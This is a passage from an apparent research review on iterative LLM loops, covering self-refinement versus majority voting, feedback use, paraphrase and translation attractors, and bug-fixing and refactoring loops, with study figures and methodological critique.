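In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared seven methods with majority voting, matching them on the total number of tokens generated. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a subset of MATH. No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Voting scored higher in all 18 comparisons where the model inspected its own output. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting.

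Mirzaei also tested self-assessment without rewriting. The model wrote eight answers and picked the one it judged best, and Mirzaei compared that choice with the most common answer among the eight. With the smallest model, the most common answer scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two benchmarks. With the largest, it scored only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher, a difference that chance could explain. Larger models therefore lost less by choosing among finished answers, but rewriting an answer remained a poor use of tokens.

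The ordinary version of Reflexion, which retries only when the model judges its answer wrong, had a different problem. The smallest model judged every answer correct, so the loop never ran a second cycle and would have looked perfectly stable in a test that recorded only the final answers.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes three possible reasons why independent attempts do better: the voting step, the longer context that revision requires, and reduced exploration once the model has seen earlier answers. Contextual drag fits the third reason, since new solutions stayed close to the old ones.

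A system can also divide its computation between revision and sampling. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) detects when revision has reached a fixed point and uses the remaining computation for a new independent attempt. Across seven models, this matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks at equal computation. It also reduced the number of sequential steps by a factor of up to 2.4, so its main benefit was speed.

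There is some evidence that stronger models gain more from revision. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) tested models on translating mathematics into a formal language that a computer can check. Independent samples worked better for weaker models, but GPT-5.4 did better with repeated self-refinement. The experiment kept the best output in both cases, so the result shows that GPT-5.4's revisions included good versions, but not that the last one was good.

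### Twelve turns with vague or specific instructions

Majority voting needs answers that can be counted, so it doesn't work for essays or research ideas. Javaji and colleagues ran 12-turn loops on this kind of open-ended work, as well as on code and mathematics. Their loops kept neither the original task nor any older attempts, which makes them a useful contrast to loops that keep a history.

Each of the three domains had 50 tasks. The domains were proposing a scientific idea from a keyword, writing data-science code, and solving very hard competition math problems. The four models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Three instructions were vague ("improve it", "make it better" and "refine it"). Each domain also had two specific instructions: more novelty or more practicality for ideas, more speed or more readability for code, and more detail or a different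 method for math.

Javaji and colleagues tracked four quantities besides quality. If V(t) is the encoded meaning of the response at turn t, and cos is the cosine similarity between two encodings, then

distance from the origin at turn t = 1 − cos(V(1), V(t))

volatility at turn t = 1 − cos(V(t−1), V(t))

Volatility and distance from the origin are both zero when the meaning has not changed. A loop that alternates between two very different versions has high volatility, but its distance from the origin keeps returning to zero. Novelty is the share of two- and three-word phrases that had not appeared in any earlier turn. Growth is the length of the response divided by the length of the first turn's response, measured in lines for code and in words otherwise.

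Ideas moved furthest from their starting points. When the instruction asked for novelty, Claude's final ideas were at a distance of 0.73 from the first ones, and 84 percent of their phrases were new. Llama's final ideas were at a distance of 0.38, and only 8 percent of their phrases were new, although they had grown to more than 16 times their original length. In one of Claude's runs, a plan to track ocean currents with swarms of tiny sensors had become one involving engineered plankton by the second turn, and by the twelfth it described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. A judge model's originality score rose from 6 to 9 out of 10, while its feasibility score fell from 5 to 1.

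The original task included a request for a feasible idea, but that request was no longer in the prompt. Asking for practicality had the opposite effect, and by the eighth turn Claude's ideas scored near the maximum for feasibility. The repeated instruction strongly influenced how the ideas changed over the loop.

In code, the main sign of drift was increasing length. After 12 turns of "make it better", Claude's programs were 44 times as long as at the start and GPT-OSS-20B's were 34 times as long. When Claude was told to increase speed, the judge's rating of how well its code suited the size of the problem fell from 9.3 to 2.4 out of 10.

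In mathematics, by contrast, solutions could grow much longer and still be correct. When GPT-OSS-20B was told to elaborate on each step, its solutions became 38 times as long, and 74 percent were correct at the end. Claude finished at 76 percent under the same instruction, whereas asking for an alternative method often left accuracy below 20 percent.

If the figures are right, Llama's 82 percent with this instruction is a striking exception to Mirzaei's results, because voting over its poor first answers would probably not do as well. But another language model, Gemini, graded the solutions, and it is surprising that Llama, with 8 billion parameters, finished ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.0 on problems this hard. The study did not include independent sampling, which would have helped show how much the revisions contributed.

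Single runs could also reverse direction. On one problem, Claude gave the wrong threshold at first, corrected it to 14 at the third turn, and kept that answer through the sixth. At the seventh it returned to the wrong answer, 15, and kept it until the end. An experiment that stopped after five turns would have recorded a successful correction.

### Knowing what to fix

An instruction such as "make it more practical" gives a direction but does not identify a particular fault. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference identifying faults makes. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and each has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion.

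Each of the 34 models had up to five turns. In self-directed refinement, the model received no feedback and decided whether to continue. In guided refinement, feedback identified the criteria that the model's last answer had failed. The table shows the share of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-directed | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
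| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points or lost more than 2.5. Scores stayed flat partly because most models ended their own loops early, after three or four turns on average. DeepSeek-R1 also used 70 percent fewer reasoning tokens in its later reviews than in the first turn.

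The large gains with guidance should be read with caution because the same checklist supplied both the feedback and the score. A model that fixes each listed fault will pass even if its answer has not improved in other ways. Still, when Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the full list of criteria without saying which ones it had failed, its pass rate reached 75.8 percent. This helps locate the difficulty, since the model could make most of the repairs once it knew what a good answer required.

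Lee and colleagues also tried giving feedback on only half of the criteria. Models fixed the faults that the feedback identified but improved little on the criteria it left out.

### When correct feedback fails

Models do not always correct a mistake, even when accurate feedback identifies it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem, with all earlier answers and feedback in the context. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini compared it with the correct answer, and with a full solution where one existed, then explained the mistake. A filter removed the final answer from this feedback.

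The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then slowed. Jiang and colleagues compared the results with the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback successfully. The best models finished 15 to 25 percent below that target on AIME 2024 and 3 to 8 percent below it on GPQA. No model exceeded 20 percent accuracy on an artificial task that applied the multiplication rules of base 16 to ordinary decimal numbers.

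To find out why problems remained unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the failures of both versions of Claude on four of the nine tasks. In 63 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the task and version, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude had not used it properly. Human annotators agreed with 96 percent of the classifications they checked. The 100 percent figures include those for AIME, which are based on few failures because the task had only 30 problems.

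More detailed feedback helped more. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3 percent on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But on multiple-choice questions, models often chose the same one or two options again after being told those were wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tried to break this pattern by raising the temperature after each failure, which made little difference. This worked better when the model also wrote 25 answers at a time and the procedure discarded any that repeated a failed one, but accuracy still fell short of the target. They found no clear link between the resistance and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps.

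Contextual drag is a plausible contributor, because every failed answer stayed in the model's context. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it never gave the model the feedback without its old attempts. Only wrong answers went back to the model, so accuracy could not fall and the experiment could not measure corruption.

### One outside check in ten iterations

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested whether a single piece of outside information would change the course of a loop. The study ran 144 sequences of ten iterations on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks, using the small models GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In every sequence the model reviewed its own previous output, and in half of them it also received one outside check at the third iteration, such as a calculation or a verified fact.

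Without the check, the edit distance between successive versions fell from 0.193 in early iterations to 0.087 in later ones. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. With the check, edit distance rose by 28 percent, from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 just after it. DeVilling concludes that self-review without outside information tends to become repetitive, and that even a small check can interrupt the repetition.

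The design makes that conclusion hard to support. The models were prompted not to add new information except during the check, so the instructions themselves encouraged repetition. One would also expect edit distance to increase when a model adds a new fact, whether or not the answer improves. Not every loop settled, either. Only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 sequences without a check met the study's threshold for a plateau, and Gemini was still changing about a sixth of its text per iteration in the later rounds.

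DeVilling's forum post on the study, *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, acknowledges that the experiment did not cover larger models such as GPT-4 or Claude Opus and does not prove that models are unable to correct themselves. The results show only that these three models made smaller edits over time under this prompt.

### When outside feedback stabilises a loop

Outside feedback can protect right answers from further revision and, separately, help the model repair wrong ones. The loop's stability comes from the protection, even if the model ignores all the comments it receives. Jiang and colleagues could guarantee this protection because their checker had access to the correct answers.

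Most users have no answer key, and their tests and reviewers make mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of right answers in each cycle, and the model introduces errors into half of those when it redoes them, each cycle makes 2.5 percent of the right answers wrong. If the checker's mistakes are random and the loop continues after an answer is accepted, a right answer has about an 8 percent chance of staying right through a hundred cycles. Ending the loop at the first acceptance avoids most of this risk, but it keeps any wrong answer the checker accepts.

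The loop can stay stuck on a wrong answer even with a reliable checker, as happened in many runs in *Feedback Friction*. If the model keeps returning to answers that have already failed, the results on contextual drag favour starting again without the old drafts over revising again.

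## Repeated paraphrasing and translation: fixed points and cycles

A correction loop fixes errors, but it also rewrites text that had nothing wrong with it. An experimenter can isolate the effect of rewriting by having a model rephrase a text many times, or repeatedly translate it into another language and back. The model has no errors to fix, so any change comes from its own tendencies and from chance. These loops give a baseline for correction loops. If a correction loop makes every document blander, and the same model does this when only rephrasing, the corrections are probably not the cause.

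### A cycle of two paraphrases

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that repeated paraphrasing usually stops producing new wordings, even though most sentences have many possible paraphrases. They had eight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, with each output becoming the next input. In one of GPT-4o-mini's chains, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

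To measure this, they compared each version with the one two rounds earlier. If d is the edit distance between two texts, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1, then

periodicity = 1 − average of d(x(t), x(t−2)) over rounds 3 to 15

A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A loop stuck at a fixed point would also score 1, so the score alone can't establish a cycle. A grid of distances between every pair of rounds gives better evidence, because even rounds resembled each other, as did odd rounds.

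Wang and colleagues explain the cycle by reversibility. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and the instruction to paraphrase discourages the model from returning B itself. In a variation that supports this explanation, they also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both the current and previous versions. The loop then settled into a cycle of three.

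The first paraphrase is less reversible than the later ones. At the start of a chain, the model predicted the earlier text poorly from the later one, but within a few rounds it did this about as well as it predicted forwards. The human phrasing disappears early, and the loop then moves among phrasings to which the model already assigns high probability.

Changing the loop weakened the cycle without removing it. The cycle persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random each round, and when they alternated among four models. Raising GPT-4o-mini's temperature made successive versions differ more, but the two-step pattern remained until the text became nonsense. The table shows how some other changes affected the periodicity of paragraphs.

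| Change to the loop | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt demanding varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Even the score of 0.67 means that versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, about half the distance between a text and its direct paraphrase (0.68).

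The selection method favoured repetition. In each round the model produced ten candidates and the researchers kept the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness from sampling. When they kept the least probable candidate instead, the outputs were less periodic but also less faithful to the original meaning.

### When the model may leave the text alone

In their abstract-polishing loop, Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid needless synonyms, whereas a paraphrasing prompt requires a change every time. At temperature 0, all 50 abstracts reached a point where a round changed nothing, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 did so within ten rounds.

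Many of those abstracts later started changing again. At the default temperature, 19 abstracts that had come back unchanged at some point were edited in the final round, leaving only 28 unchanged in that round. The same happened to four abstracts at temperature 0, so those runs were not fully deterministic. A single unchanged round is therefore weak evidence that a loop has finished.

Neither study tested the other's combination of prompt and model, so the difference between their results may be due to the prompt, the model or both. Wang and colleagues also ran a polishing loop, which scored 0.86 for periodicity, but they used older models.

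Whether a loop appears to cycle also depends on what is measured. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, tracked the encoded meaning of each version instead of its wording. A paraphrasing loop settled into one region of meaning and did not oscillate. The wording could still have cycled, since replacing "safeguard" with "protection" and back barely changes the meaning. With the same model, a loop that repeatedly negated its input never settled. The reversibility explanation does not easily account for this, because negating a statement twice should restore it.

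### First recurrence time

Geng and colleagues looked for exact repeats. They took the first sentence of 150 documents from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news). Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini each rephrased every sentence 50 times. The researchers tested both greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, and sampling at temperature 0.7.

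Their main statistic is the first recurrence time, the first round whose output exactly matches any earlier state:

R = the smallest t such that x(t) = x(j) for some j < t

If nothing repeats within T rounds, they set R to T + 1. Qwen2.5-7B's two-sentence loop, mentioned earlier, came from greedy decoding and begins like this:

- x(0) = "We begin with a prologue."
- x(1) = "We start with a prologue."
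- x(2) = "We begin with a prologue."

Here R is 2, because x(2) equals x(0). Llama-3.1-8B began with the same sentence but moved to "The story commences with a prologue", then to "The narrative begins with a prologue", and alternated between those two. Its first recurrence time was 3. Both loops have a period of two, but Llama's never returned to the original sentence.

With sampling, Qwen2.5-7B was still alternating between the same two sentences in round 50. Llama-3.1-8B kept adding material, although the prompt had asked it to preserve the meaning. By round 50 its five-word sentence had grown to 36 words and described the prologue as offering "essential background information" and laying "a solid foundation" for later events.

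Across the three collections, greedy chains usually entered a fixed point or a short cycle within a few rounds, while sampled chains produced many more distinct sentences. Geng and colleagues extended the sampled GPT-4o-mini chains to 500 rounds to see whether they would run out of new sentences.

| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sentences in 50 rounds (mean) | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
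| Distinct sentences in 500 rounds (mean) | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Chains still producing new sentences in rounds 451–500 | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |

New sentences became rarer but kept appearing. For film scripts, about half of the first 50 rounds produced a sentence not seen before, compared with 18 percent of the next 450. A run of 50 rounds can therefore miss many of the sentences a sampled chain will later produce.

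### Why paragraphs rarely repeat exactly

A paragraph repeats only when all its sentences repeat in the same round. Suppose a paragraph has eight sentences, and in each round the model picks one of five equally likely versions of each sentence. Any single sentence must repeat by the sixth round, but the paragraph has 5⁸, or 390,625, possible versions, so its first exact repeat would take nearly 800 rounds on average.

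Geng and colleagues found this pattern when they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 paragraphs 50 times with sampling. Whole paragraphs seldom recurred, but individual sentences did. "Suddenly, the ghost appears" turned up 41 times in one set of runs, and "Hooray for best friends!" turned up 50 times. Checking only for exact repeats of the whole text would have missed this local stability. For longer texts, experimenters can check for repeated sentences, or measure the distance between versions, as Wang and colleagues did.

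### Why a random loop need not settle down

With sampling, it makes more sense to ask whether the probabilities settle than whether the text does. The wording might keep changing while the chance of seeing each version approaches a fixed value. The two-state model of right and wrong answers usually behaves this way. But a loop with fixed rules and fixed probabilities of moving from one version to another need not approach a single set of long-run probabilities.

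One reason is that the loop may have several closed sets of states, which it can enter but not leave. When GPT-4o-mini translated "We begin with a prologue" into French and back, it got the same sentence every time. If another sentence also always comes back unchanged, each sentence is a closed set with one state, and the starting text determines where the loop ends up. A loop that preserved meaning perfectly would have at least one closed set for every meaning.

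The other reason is a cycle. If a loop always goes from A to B and from B to A, a run that starts at A is at A in every even round and at B in every odd round. Over a long run it spends half its time at each, but its probability of being at A keeps switching between 1 and 0.

Sampling does not guarantee that a loop will eventually leave a closed set, even though the model gives every token some probability. Geng and colleagues used top-p, a common setting that discards the least likely tokens before each choice, so some moves are impossible. Even when escape is possible, it may be too rare to observe. If the chance of leaving a set is one in a thousand per round, about 95 percent of 50-round runs will never leave it.

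They also tested whether their 500-round chains had settled. From the first half of each chain, they estimated how often each common sentence led to each of the others, and used this to calculate how often each sentence should appear in the long run. These long-run frequencies predicted the second half less well than the frequencies observed in the first half. They concluded that the chains had not reached a stable distribution after 500 rounds.

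### Translation and the loss of facts

Translation chains can also combine harmless changes with permanent ones. When GPT-4o-mini repeatedly translated a sentence about Elizabeth reading Darcy's letter into French and back, the first round changed "reads" to "read", and the present tense never returned. The phrase "mix of emotions" sometimes became "mixture of emotions" and later changed back.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, put texts of 100 to 200 words through 100 round-trip translations, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing £50,000 car. Llama repeatedly translated the item into Thai and back. By round 10, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By round 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and by round 100 the compensation had gone to a small car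 that collided with a rock.

To measure such losses, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to split each version into small factual claims and check them against the original text. When news articles were translated repeatedly, Llama's score fell about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral's more than five times as fast. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. Scores also fell steadily over 100 rounds of rephrasing.

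The most complicated chains passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in each round, with Llama and Mistral alternating at random. Only about 5 percent of the claims were still supported after 10 rounds, and 4 percent after 100. An experimenter who began measuring at round 10 would have found the loop almost perfectly stable, because few supported claims remained by then.

Temperature had a large effect. On the French chain, with the temperature close to zero, Llama lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept losing facts. This helps reconcile these results with those of Wang and colleagues, who found cycles when they kept only the most probable candidate in each round. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or alter details also slowed the loss. Laban and colleagues used a different kind of round trip to test document editing.

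### Estimating where a chain is heading

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) looks beyond exact repeats and surviving facts, and tests whether a chain moves a text towards a particular length or tone. The researchers passed 20 human-written texts, including abstracts, news articles and social media comments, through 50 retellings each. Six models, from Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o-mini, performed three tasks: rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it, and continuing it. The researchers repeated every chain five times and measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

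Their method plots a property's value after 50 rounds against its value in the original text, then fits a straight line:

final value = a + s × initial value

If the slope s is 1 and a is 0, the chain has preserved the differences between texts. If s is 0, all the texts are expected to end at the same value, wherever they started. To forecast the next 50 rounds, the method puts the final value back into the same equation. When s is between −1 and 1, repeating this leads to the value at which input and output are equal:

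position = a/(1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

Suppose the property is length in characters, with a = 300 and s = 0.4. The position is then 500 and the strength is 0.6. A text of 1,000 characters would have 700 after 50 rounds, 580 after 100 and 532 after 150. If the pull is the same in every round, each round closes less than 2 percent of the remaining gap to 500, which would be very hard to detect in a one-round test.

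The two-state model has the same form, with a = c and s = 1 − c − γ. Its position is the long-run accuracy, c/(c + γ), and its strength is c + γ. When the strength is high, the starting point soon stops mattering.

Perez and colleagues found that attractors were strongest when the model continued the text and weakest when it rephrased. Because these tasks differ in several ways, the researchers also asked Llama-3-8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical", keeping the instructions otherwise identical. More freedom again produced stronger attractors for every property except length. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties, and it quickly fell to nearly zero.

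One starting text was a furious message that included the words "you are no friend of mine". After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it was a calm explanation of why the writer needed to end a friendship. After 50 continuations instead, it was a tribute to a dead friend.

A single round could also give the wrong ranking of models. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic output than Llama-3-8B at first, but after nine rounds Llama's output was much less toxic.

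The method has an important weakness, because a straight line can give only one position. With both Llama models, the positivity scores gathered around two separate values, so the estimated position could fall between them, where few texts score. This is the problem of several closed sets again, and a plot of the final values would reveal it. The forecast also assumes that the second 50 rounds work like the first 50. As a check, the researchers compared positions estimated from the first 10 rounds with the results after 50, but they judged the match only by eye.

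### Repeated changes to programs

Code might behave differently, since a small edit can change what a program does. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to make 300 successive changes to short programs that steer an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid change, whether or not it improved the program. They counted the distinct programs in each chain and the distinct skeletons, which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

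The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 71 percent of the 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs, and in 87 percent it produced fewer than 20 skeletons. A conventional method that replaces random parts of a program produced about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain, so the programming language allowed plenty of variety. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because many of the prompts asked for small changes while the random method could replace a large part of the program.

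Two-step cycles were also common here. One chain alternated between two programs for most of its 300 steps. Loops that repair faulty code can also cycle by removing and restoring a fault, but there was no fault in this case.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Over 30 runs per prompt, asking for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons, while asking for "a small mutation" led to 52 programs and only 1.7 skeletons. The effect was hard to predict because prompts with similar meanings could give very different results.

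Models differed just as much. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six distinct programs in a chain, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, counting the original, and 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it. Each model had only one chain per prompt, but the gap between the extremes is too large to dismiss.

Such differences make it risky to apply the paraphrasing and translation results to the strongest models of 2026. Most of those experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters or models from the GPT-4o generation, and their texts were rarely longer than a paragraph. Most tasks also required the model to preserve meaning, whereas a correction loop must sometimes change it. A baseline for a correction loop should therefore use the same model, texts and sampling settings as that loop, and change only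 the instruction, from correcting to rephrasing.

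## A hundred rounds of bug-fixing on the same program

Rephrasing loops show how a model changes text that needs no correction. A bug-fixing loop adds an instruction to look for errors. Its results are easy to score because an experimenter can run every version of the program against the same tests. Wang-Lin and colleagues ran such loops with two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, to see what happens when nobody checks the fixes.

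Their programs came from CodeContests+, a collection of programming competition entries. They chose 20 problems at random and 40 C++ programs for each, some correct and some not. A typical program had about 40 lines. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test for its problem (23 on average) within a time limit.

In each turn, the model received only the current program and a note that it "may or may not contain bugs", with no record of earlier turns. With whole-file editing, the model returned the complete corrected program. With single edits, it wrote a short assessment, named the most important bug if it found one, and gave a passage to search for and its replacement. At temperature 0, a run ended when the program matched an earlier version. At temperature 0.7, a run could last 100 turns.

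The prompt did not include the problem that the program was meant to solve, so Wang-Lin and colleagues' models had to guess each program's purpose from code that might be wrong. This makes the task harder than ordinary debugging. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) gives the example of a function that tests for odd numbers when it should test for even ones. The function runs without an error message, and the fault shows only when its output is compared with the expected answer.

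### More damage than repair

The table shows the correction rate (c) and the corruption rate (γ) per turn at temperature 0. The first pair of columns covers runs that began with a correct program, and the second pair covers runs that began with an incorrect one.

| Model and type of edit | c, correct start | γ, correct start | c, incorrect start | γ, incorrect start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, single edits | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
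| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single edits | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

In runs that started from correct programs, Qwen2.5-7B with single edits broke 42.4 percent of the correct programs it reviewed and repaired 4.1 percent of the incorrect ones. The loop itself had broken all of the incorrect programs.

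With single edits, both models repaired their own damage more often than the original authors' mistakes, possibly because a model can undo a bad edit by reversing it, whereas an original mistake may need a new idea. The opposite was true of Gemini with whole-file edits. It corrected 10.1 percent of incorrect programs in runs that began with an author's mistake and 4.0 percent in runs that began with working code.

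The corruption and correction rates are much closer together with whole-file edits, and in Gemini's runs from incorrect programs, corrections were more frequent than corruptions. But when the loop starts with working code, the improvement is smaller than it looks. Gemini's gap narrowed mostly because both rates fell. Its corruption rate was 4.7 times its correction rate with single edits and still 4.1 times with whole-file edits.

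These figures also contradict the assumption that the rates are constant. For Gemini's whole-file loop, the long-run accuracy formula, c/(c + γ), gives 20 percent with the rates from correct starts and 58 percent with the rates from incorrect starts. Constant rates would give the same answer in both cases. A forecast for a bug-fixing loop therefore must account for where the faults came from.

The rates were lower at a temperature of 0.7. With whole-file edits, both models broke about 1.5 percent of correct programs per turn when they started from working code, and repaired less than 1 percent of incorrect ones. These lower rates don't show that sampling is safer, because sampled runs probably included many turns in which a settled program did not change, which lowers the average. Even a constant rate of 1.5 percent would leave only 22 percent of correct programs intact throughout 100 turns.

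### How the runs ended

Wang-Lin and colleagues sorted the runs at temperature 0 by how they ended. With single edits, they found these types of ending:

- *No bugs found.* The model answers "None" and leaves the program alone.
- *An identical edit.* The model reports a bug but replaces the passage with an exact copy. In one run, Gemini objected to the position of a "break" statement, then supplied a fix that left it in the same place.
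- *A failed edit.* The model tries to replace a passage that does not exist.
- *Degenerate text.* The output gets stuck repeating itself, often in comments, although the prompt forbade adding any.
- *A repeating cycle.* The loop returns to an earlier version that differs from the current one. Some cycles contain only passing programs, some only failing ones, and some a mixture.

Only the first ending means that the model considered the program finished, although an identical or failed edit also leaves the code unchanged.

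Single edits produced more and longer cycles than whole-file edits, took more turns to settle, and more often ended in degenerate text. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep its logic consistent, whereas a model making single edits must leave compensating changes for a later turn. They also conjecture that a model often has one preferred way to write a given program, which it produces when it rewrites the file. If it can change only one passage, it may mistake a different but valid approach for an error.

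Only the single-edit prompt asked for a written assessment first. The researchers added this step to whole-file editing with Gemini and concluded that the edits, not the assessment, caused the cycles. But the single-edit prompt also limited the model to one bug per turn, and the experiment did not separate the effect of that limit from that of the edit format.

The model had no history to work from, so it could not detect that it was undoing its own work. A record of past edits might help, but the evidence from paraphrasing is discouraging. Showing a model one earlier version only lengthened its cycle from two versions to three.

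### A direction for "buggy code"

Qwen2.5-7B's weights are public, so Wang-Lin and colleagues could look inside it for the source of the false alarms. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. The researchers asked Qwen whether each program contained a bug, allowing only "Y" or "N" as an answer, and kept the programs for which one answer had a probability above 90 percent. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt and calculated

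v = average activation for "Y" programs − average activation for "N" programs

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. From about layer 19 onward, a program's position along this direction predicted Qwen's answer almost perfectly. The two groups reflect Qwen's answers rather than the test results, so the direction shows whether Qwen believes a program has a bug.

The researchers tested whether the direction v merely reflected Qwen's preparation to write the letter "Y". They compared v with the direction that makes "Y" more likely than "N" in the output, and the two were no more alike than random directions would be. Moving the activations along v also changed how many faults Qwen counted in a separate task, where it answered with a list of numbers.

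They then steered the bug-fixing loop by adding a multiple of v to the activations at layer 22:

steered activation = original activation + k × v

Positive values of k push Qwen towards believing that there is a bug. At k = 0.5, the runs became only slightly longer, because Qwen more often tried to replace passages that did not exist, and those failed edits ended the loop. At k = 0.7, it described a working "Hello, World!" program as correct, then reported a bug in it. At k = −0.7, it reported no bug in a program that printed "Hello, Word!" instead of "Hello, World!"

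At k = −0.5, the loop stopped editing programs, so the corruption and correction rates both fell to zero. Steering changed how readily Qwen reported bugs but didn't make it better at recognising them. A user with mostly working programs would do better with this setting than with the unsteered loop, but would get the same result without running any loop.

### Rewriting code for readability

Loops that rewrite code don't always break it this often. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to refactor 230 Java files for readability, reorganising the code without changing what it does. The files were 50 to 200 lines long and came from a public collection of well-written teaching examples. Each file went through five successive iterations at temperature 0, and the model had no memory of earlier iterations.

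In the first iteration, only 45 percent of lines stayed the same. That share rose to 76 percent in the second, then to 86, 89 and 92 percent. GPT-5.1 first split the code into more, smaller methods, renamed variables and removed comments, then made fewer changes. About 8 percent of lines were still changing in the last iteration, so the loop had not reached a fixed point.

The prompt affected whether GPT-5.1 made fewer changes over time. When the prompt emphasized variable and method names, the model kept renaming them, affecting about 20 percent of the lines in each iteration, compared with 5 percent under the general prompt. It changed some names back and forth. An instruction to improve names, like an instruction to find a bug, gives the model something to change every time.

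Peitek and colleagues also started the loop from two altered versions of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. They conclude that all versions move towards a common form that the model treats as readable, but their similarity scores support this only weakly. The similarity between the original and the version without comments fell from 0.98 to about 0.87, while the scores for the other pairs rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87. The evidence that changes become rarer is stronger than the evidence that the versions converge.

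The researchers checked whether the code still worked by running the available unit tests, which covered 154 of the files. The pass rate fell by less than 1 percentage point per iteration. Most failures involved edge cases, such as empty input, and later iterations occasionally fixed one.

This is far less damage than in the bug-fixing loops, but the measures differ. Peitek and colleagues report the share of individual tests that passed, while Wang-Lin and colleagues required a program to pass all of them. A program that fails one test in ten scores 90% on the first measure and zero on the second. Peitek and colleagues also did not count failures caused by superficial changes, such as a reworded error message.

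GPT-5.1 is also a stronger model than the two used to fix bugs. That may explain some of the difference in damage, although an earlier version of the readability study with GPT-4.1 mini showed the same trend towards fewer changes. The instruction probably matters too, because refactoring is supposed to preserve a program's behaviour, whereas fixing a bug is supposed to change it. Trying to fix a bug that doesn't exist therefore leads directly to damage.

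### False alarms and missed failures

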